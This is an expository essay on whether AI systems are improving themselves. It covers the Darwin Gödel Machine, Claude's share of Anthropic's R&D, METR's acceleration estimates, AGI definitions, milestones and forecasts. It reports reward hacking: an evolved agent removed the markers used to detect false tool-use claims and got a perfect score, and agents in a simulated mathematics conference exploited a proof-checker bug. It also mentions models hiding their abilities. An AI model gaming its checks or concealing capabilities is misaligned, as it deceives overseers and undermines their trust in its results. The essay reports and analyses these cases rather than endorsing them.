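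The scoring function determines how much we can trust a result. Software can check exactly whether a multiplication method gives the right answer. A simulator that replayed past workloads scored the scheduling rule, so a rule could score well by exploiting differences between the simulator and a real data centre. But the rule was short, readable code, which let engineers inspect it before using it.

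### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar search to a coding agent's own harness. Its name refers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program from 2003 that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests:

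1. The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
2. The software chooses a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
3. A model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement. The parent then edits its own code to make that improvement.
4. The software tests the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

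The first agent solved 20% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights never changed. The improvements were things a programmer might have added, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or trying several solutions and picking the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

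The researchers used the same tasks to guide the search and to calculate the final score, which favours lucky agents. On 200 tasks, the largest SWE-bench set they used, chance typically moves a score of 50% by about 3.5 points. Picking the luckiest of 80 equally good agents would therefore add fewer than ten points, well short of the 30-point gain.

Two experiments help explain that gain. When the first agent made all the edits, so that later agents could not apply their improved skills to editing themselves, the best score was 39%. When the researchers kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, the best score was 23%. The archive mattered most, because a change that lowers the score at first can lead to a better design later. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents make better edits, accounts for about 11 of the 30 points gained.

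The search also produced an agent that cheated. The researchers had asked for agents that would stop claiming to have run tools they had not run, and the scoring software used special markers in the record to detect these false claims. The agent removed the markers and got a perfect score without fixing the problem. The researchers could see this because the harness is readable code. A similar change in the weights would be much harder to find.

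As of late 2026, improving the harness is a partial advantage. A better harness can raise results a great deal without training a new model, and Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, which differed greatly between two harnesses, show that there is still much to gain. But automatic improvement needs a score that measures the real goal, and people usually supply that score and approve the result.

### How much of its own development Claude does

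AI companies also use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and it is probably a little low because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

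Claude's share of the code doesn't measure its share of the work, because an engineer may spend a day deciding what to build and a minute asking Claude to write it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Code review has also become a bottleneck there, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied.

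Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic has already optimised its real training code, so this result does not mean that it can train Claude 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. Like AlphaEvolve's tasks, the test has a fixed goal and a score that software can calculate.

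Another experiment gave the agents more freedom. They had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one, and they designed all the experiments themselves. Anthropic measured the result as a share of a gap:

gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules.

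### Choosing what to do next

Research also requires judgement about which experiment to run. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Each model received the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and what the researcher had done. It chose Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

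The test favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher could have done better. At 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers could have done better at a fifth of their decisions, a model with success rates of 64% and 20% would win about 29% overall. The rise from 51% to 64% still suggests progress, although the judge was also a Claude model.

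In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

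Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds of the total still needed close direction. None of the measured work reached AL5, which, according to Mint, would require an AI system to identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution without a person.

The index depends on how Anthropic's own models classified each task, based on internal records such as Slack messages. If many tasks were already close to the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement could move a large share of them across it. The rise from 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much.

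In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct its work and set the priorities. The name may suggest more independence than the system has, since OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with longer tasks.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

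Producing finished research is a harder test than writing code or completing single steps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result.

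Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges knew their own approach to each question, which may have made them stricter. Newer models may also do better. But the study tested whether an expert would accept the finished research, which the companies' measures mostly leave out. The result also fits Anthropic's account that Claude carries out experiments very well but has large gaps in judgement when choosing goals.

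As of late 2026, AI models have a partial advantage in building their successors. They do much of the work faster than people could, but no model builds its successor alone. People still choose the main goals and decide which results to trust.

### Whether development has sped up

Faster coding may not make the models improve faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) found no sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress.

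METR reached a higher estimate in November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its overall judgement was that the company's AI capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the result depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

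| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, across different methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

The estimate of 1.9 is higher than Anthropic's earlier figures partly because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The September finding and METR's therefore contradict each other less than they seem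 to, though three new models are limited evidence that the faster pace is sustained.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not account for how long it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

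Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on commercial and safety grounds in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify.

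The index may also exaggerate real progress, because it measures tasks with clear answers and because the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff gave even higher estimates. In informal polls in October, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, it had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey because of the small sample, the framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

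The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had crossed the threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

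### When improvement sustains itself

If better AI speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research further. But improvements also tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A standard model from the economics of growth compares these two effects:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same chips. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

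With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the previous one.

| λ | β | Length of the first three doublings | Result |
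|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months | Progress accelerates |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 12, 12 and 12 months | Progress continues at a steady rate |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months | Progress slows down |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. In a real system, some limit would stop the growth long before then and produce an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows where that limit is for AI research.

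Without more chips or people, progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) estimated the ratio λ/β at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes all three rows of the table, so we can't tell from the available data which row is right.

The model also assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people do part of it, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go twice as fast. This would reconcile Anthropic's staff polls with METR's estimate. But even infinitely fast AI could then raise the pace to only 2.2 times the original, unless it learned to do some of the remaining 45%, such as choosing experiments.

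Anthropic argues that this remaining work may matter less than it seems. Major new ideas in AI are years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude's judgement never improved, it could let each researcher direct far more experiments. This is a good argument that the gain would be large, but without further automation the gain would eventually level off.

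Experiments also need chips, which software cannot produce. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently algorithms use it, grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. AI research mainly affects the last factor. If algorithms improved twice as fast, that factor would rise to 9 and effective compute would grow about 34-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is only about 45% faster.

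If benchmark scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the overall pace of improvement with no change in chips or spending would require algorithms to improve about 3.2 times as fast. Either AI has sped up algorithm research at Anthropic by more than METR's headline figure, or scores have also risen for other reasons, such as more training on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks.

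Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and isn't confident in this conclusion. Experts at an earlier workshop, described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), also disagreed about where automation would lead.

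Ramez Naam was sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His criticism usefully balances benchmark scores, since a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement depends on success at real research. OpenAI's October figures weaken it somewhat, because agents there were completing far more research tasks alone than in March. Naam also wrote before METR published results that included Anthropic's unreleased models.

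One year of faster progress is consistent with several rows of the table. If better AI tools gave Anthropic a one-off boost, its pace could settle at about twice the old rate. If the loop is accelerating, the pace should keep rising through 2027 even if the company's computing power and staff grow no faster than before.

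## What would complete the combination

Faster AI research could help frontier models gain the digital advantages they still lack. Gaining one may matter more than that advantage would on its own, because many of the advantages make each other more valuable.

### One lesson, with and without lasting learning

Suppose an accounting firm uses 1,000 copies of a model as auditors. One copy discovers that a supplier has been splitting large bills into smaller ones, each just below the amount that needs a manager's signature. It also notices subtler signs that this supplier's records are unreliable.

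In today's systems, both lessons are in that copy's context window. The software can save the trick with the bills as a note, and the other 999 copies can read it the next day. The subtler signs are hard to put into words, so most of them disappear when the session ends. After a year, a copy also has to search thousands of notes and may not realise that one applies.

Suppose the system can also learn permanently. Once someone confirms the fraud, a training program turns the record of the audit into a change in the weights, combines it with changes from the other copies' work, and tests the result on old cases. The next morning, all 1,000 copies start with both lessons and an empty context window. They can then notice things that only make sense to an auditor who has already learned them.

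Suppose each of N copies learns one useful lesson a day, and a share u of these lessons is new to the group. If the copies keep and share everything, each has N × u × t lessons after t days. With invented values of 1,000 copies and 1% new lessons, each copy would gain ten lessons a day.

| System, leaving notes aside | Lessons each auditor can use after 250 working days |
|---|---|
| 1,000 copies without lasting learning | 1, from the current day |
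| One person who remembers everything | 250 |
| 1,000 copies that each learn alone | 250 |
| 1,000 copies that learn and share | 2,500 |

If copies can keep what they learn and share it, each extra copy makes all the others better at their work instead of only adding one more worker. A faster copy can learn more because it gets through more cases a day, and a copy that can work alone for weeks can learn things that never come up in an hour.

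Mistakes spread the same way. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents picked up the trick. Some protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats.

Multiplying digital advantages is also only a rough guide to their combined effect, because different tasks need different advantages. Translating Bun, for example, required many copies and good tests, but no lasting learning. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly warn against multiplying capability, autonomy and access into one universal formula for catastrophic risk, because different factors matter in different cases.

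### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to see how uneven a model's abilities are. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, each worth ten points. These come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people.

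| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets only three points for speed because most of the speed tests measure skills such as reaction time and moving a pointer, where it is slow. A typical question about storing memories is what the main conflict was in a film the user showed the model last weekend. The profile describes a single mind, so it has no entry for copying or shared learning.

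*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 audit of AGI definitions, credits the framework with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so a system cannot pass by doing well on only a few favourable ones. The framework's researchers chose the equal weights themselves and acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple average lets strengths cancel out weaknesses. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero would make the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. By Fourati's calculations, GPT-5 scores 58% with the simple average and 16% with the geometric mean. Averaging over a range of stricter and more lenient formulas gives 24%.

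The 16% depends heavily on that tiny number. If it were 1% instead of about a millionth, GPT-5 would score about 39%. The effect of closing the gap is more informative. Fourati simulated raising the score for storing memories from 0% to 30%. This adds only three points to the simple average but, by the same arithmetic, raises the geometric mean to about 55%.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this objection. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. They recommend publishing the whole profile because a model with a total of 90% but no long-term storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

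They do not seem to have scored a newer model. In August 2026, their website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a November paper, still used their published scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, but highly doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

GPT-6 Astra revived the argument about AGI but did not settle it. On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, wrote that AGI had arrived. Marcus, who helped write the ten-part definition, replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises both men. It faults Marcus for then turning to ten requirements from a bet, several of which are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. A score for Astra on the ten abilities in the definition would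 have been more useful than either man's claim.

### Can strengths stand in for gaps?

A model might not need every missing advantage if the ones it has can compensate. Genewein and colleagues note that people's abilities have grown in recent history mainly through culture, such as textbooks and tools, because genetic change is slow. Notes and skill files could play a similar role for models, although reading them doesn't change the weights.

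A much longer context window is another possible substitute. A worker who takes in 30,000 tokens of new material a day would fill 15 million tokens in 500 days. With a cache as compact as Qwen3.6-27B's, those tokens would take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of an eight-chip B200 server. The software could also copy that cache to give a new instance all 500 days of experience.

Sharing experience between instances would be harder. A thousand instances with different experiences would have 15 billion tokens in total, and nobody can average their caches the way training averages weight changes. The model would also have to reason over the whole text, which is much harder than finding one passage in it.

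Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can create a brittle illusion of general ability. Their main example is using long context windows in place of long-term memory, which they expect to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They also argue that search tools hide a model's unreliable recall and its lack of memory built from experience. They suggest that a real remedy might be something like a LoRA module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

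Workarounds have improved a lot since then. Astra learned new games with fixed weights, and it reportedly finishes tasks that take a person a working week. But METR's tasks require little prior background, so they don't show whether notes can replace months of experience in one job. If an agent with notes improves as much over a year as a person does, it makes little difference to an employer that its weights stayed the same.

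### Milestones

The milestones below, one for each partial or missing advantage, therefore measure results where possible and leave the method open. An asterisk marks a level set by judgement, and the other levels come from published targets or definitions.

| Advantage | Test | Latest value | Level that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast work | Rise in software releases after developers adopt AI tools | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold, like the rise in pull requests* |
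| Scored practice | AI tests designed by models, as judged by METR's staff | None useful | As useful as tests by human researchers* |
| Repeated attempts | Illegitimate passes among apparent successes on tasks over eight hours | At least 16% | Under 1%* |
| Saving and branching agents | Success rate of agents restored in the middle of a task | No figure found | Same as for uninterrupted agents* |
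| Co-operation | SILO-BENCH's hardest problems, with 50 or more agents | 0% (2025 models) | Same as one agent with all the data* |
| Shared learning | Time until one copy's lesson reaches every copy's weights | Months, if at all | One day* |
| Combining fields | Discoveries that link two fields and that laboratories confirm | Best evidence is in mathematics | Several, with the model first to propose the link* |
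| Working memory | Oolong, with 128,000 tokens | Below 50% for most models (2025) | 96%, as Astra scores on exact retrieval* |
| Memory across sessions | Instructions that survive compaction in coding work | 81% | 99%* |
| Learning from experience | Gain on Continual Learning Bench | 24.1% | The gain of people on the same tasks, which nobody has published |
| Long tasks alone | Length of task at high reliability | About a week, at 50% | A month, at 95%* |
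| Self-modification | Changes to weights or harness that a deployed model chooses, makes and tests | People choose the goal and the score | Better new work with no loss of old skills, without human help* |
| Building a successor | OpenAI's research automation | "Research intern" | "Automated AI researcher", OpenAI's target for March 2028 |
| Faster AI research | Anthropic's pace of progress | About twice the 2024–25 pace | Sustained doubling of the fastest pace from before AI contributed much |
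| Freedom from human bias | Effect of the order of search results | 26 points for Opus 5 | No measurable effect* |

The human standard for learning follows from the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares AI with a well-educated adult. To apply it, someone would have to give people the same six tasks and feedback, then calculate their gain with the same formula.

A month is a natural target for long tasks because few employers would leave a worker unsupervised for longer. The target success rate is 95% because a failed month is expensive. METR has no 95% time horizon, but its 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was about 3.1 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 5.75 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach a month at 80% around the end of 2027. At the slower average since 2019, one doubling every 196 days, they would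 reach it in spring 2029. Either date could be too early for ordinary jobs, which are messier than METR's tasks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, still calls models' stability and reliability in complex real-world tasks insufficient.

A single general system would have to reach all these levels. Cursor's Tab, for example, learns from its users within hours, but it only suggests edits to code. Developers could also train a model on material similar to a particular test, so evaluators should change the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

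Outsiders might miss a milestone if a developer keeps its best model private. Amodei has said everyone would know if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" existed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* objects that a company might hide such a system, or the system might hide its own abilities.

### What forecasters expect, and of what

Published forecasts for "AGI" differ by more than 20 years, partly because they describe different things.

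| Forecast | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* scenario (April 2025) | AI that outperforms the best human programmers, then superintelligence | March 2027, then the end of 2027 |
| Khoja (October 2025) | At least 95% on the ten-ability profile | 50% chance by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Todd (2026) | AI that can automate AI research and development | 25% chance before 2029 |
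| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel (spring 2026) | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (spring 2026) | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |

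Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus is a website that combines many people's predictions. To meet its definition of "weakly general" AI, a system has to pass a few tests of language, mathematics and game-playing, while the stronger version must also assemble a complicated model car. *AI 2027* was one detailed scenario, and some of its authors expected slower progress than it describes. According to Todd, the AI Futures Project now uses separate milestones, such as an "Automated Coder" that could replace all the programmers on an AI project.

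The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were forecasting a milestone similar to AI outcompeting people in office work, which helps explain their late dates. But they may be too cautious, since the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest they substantially underestimate progress.

Adam Khoja, a co-author of the ten-ability definition, sets a target of 95%, which requires real progress on memory. The nine abilities other than storing memories add up to 90 points, so a model also needs at least half the points for storing memories. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that ordinary engineering can fix the gaps in vision, hearing and speed and reduce false answers. They think lasting memory needs a breakthrough, but only one about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his predicted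 dates.

The blog post *Continual Learning* draws the opposite conclusion, that this gap makes the arrival of AGI impossible to predict. That goes too far, because researchers already have several methods that partly work, and forecasters can still give a range of dates, though a wide one. But nobody has shown how well those methods work in a frontier model, so Khoja's estimate is mainly a judgement about how soon a solution will appear. The broader disagreement is over whether scaling up present designs is enough for AGI or a new approach is needed, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as arguably the central one in the field.

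### Would the milestones be enough?

A system that reached every level in the milestone table could do most well-defined computer work as well as a good employee, and all its copies would improve together. To outcompete people, it would also have to be cheaper. Hendrycks and colleagues draw this distinction between AGI and "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people.

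Nothing in the table requires a body. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2026 Stanford report in which robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. Plumbers and nurses would therefore keep much of their advantage even if software workers lost theirs. Todd also suspects that even a perfect score on the ten abilities would not cover skills that are hard to test. His examples of current weaknesses include organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom and running a vending machine while customers try to cheat it.

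The number of copies would limit AI at first. Under Epoch's assumptions about GPT-5, the five largest developers could run about 45 million digital workers, while roughly 3.6 billion people have jobs. But Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 45 million would become 1.1 billion after one year and 28 billion after two, unless better models needed much more computing power.

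People can also use the same models. AI working alone outcompetes a lawyer with an AI assistant only if her contribution no longer improves the result by more than it costs. Reaching every milestone would probably be enough for AI to outcompete people in much office work where a buyer can easily check the result, but it would not be enough for physical work or for decisions that the law reserves for a person.

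### The argument from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that even very capable AI would change the economy over decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, developing useful products, and people and organisations changing how they work. Progress in AI models speeds up the first stage, but other factors limit how fast the later stages can go.

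Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from it, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise production around electric motors. They expect AI adoption to be slower still in medicine and other areas where errors can kill. They describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Hospitals have good reasons to test such tools slowly. They also expect people to keep control of important decisions, and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

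Patel replied to this kind of argument in December 2025, and he thought people were using slow adoption to explain away missing abilities. If models were like human workers on a server, he argued, companies would adopt them very quickly, because such a worker could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and share the skills of the company's other AI workers. In his February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said he expected adoption to be much faster than for earlier technologies but not instant.

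The evidence partly supports each side. The software company that set out to double its engineers' output did so in under a year, far faster than factories adapted to electricity. But AI had little clear effect on its older code, and human review became a bottleneck. Patel's argument also depends on learning from experience, which today's models lack. They can read the company's documents in minutes but don't build up experience over a year of working there.

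AI developers face the fewest obstacles to adopting new models. They can use a new model internally as soon as they trust it, they understand the technology, and they need few outside approvals to change how they write code or run experiments. Slow adoption in hospitals would therefore delay much of the effect on patients but do little to slow AI research.

### Compute, data and experiments

Slow adoption limits how quickly people use AI's abilities. Genewein and colleagues list frictions that could also slow how quickly those abilities grow after AI reaches roughly human level. They treat the size of each friction as an open question.

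Computing power depends on investment, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply investment by nearly 100, and investors may not see enough return to spend that much. Better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given job by at least a factor of four a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years. Present abilities would therefore become cheap even if nobody could afford to train much larger models.

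Good human-written text may run out within the decade, and training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. One alternative is to have the model use extra computation to produce better answers, then train the next model on them, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its own search. This works best where software can check the answers. If models could also learn lastingly from their work, every job an agent did would provide new training data.

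Research also tends to get harder. Improving computer chips at the historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the increasing difficulty may slow progress only slightly, provided that AI can do the research.

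Nobody has a practical test of general ability far above the human level, and intense training on a flawed score can produce the kind of cheating that spread through the simulated conference. AI could help write and check new tests, but keeping systems with such ability safe remains an unsolved problem. Governments might also slow development after an accident or a public backlash, though competition between countries would discourage them from doing so.

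Physical experiments are the hardest friction to remove by running more copies. Chemical reactions take time, and living organisms are too complex to simulate precisely. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, eight of them in trials. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the process would be 1.25 times as fast. AI could still help by choosing better drugs to test. If it raised the success rate of trials from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although each would still take eight years.
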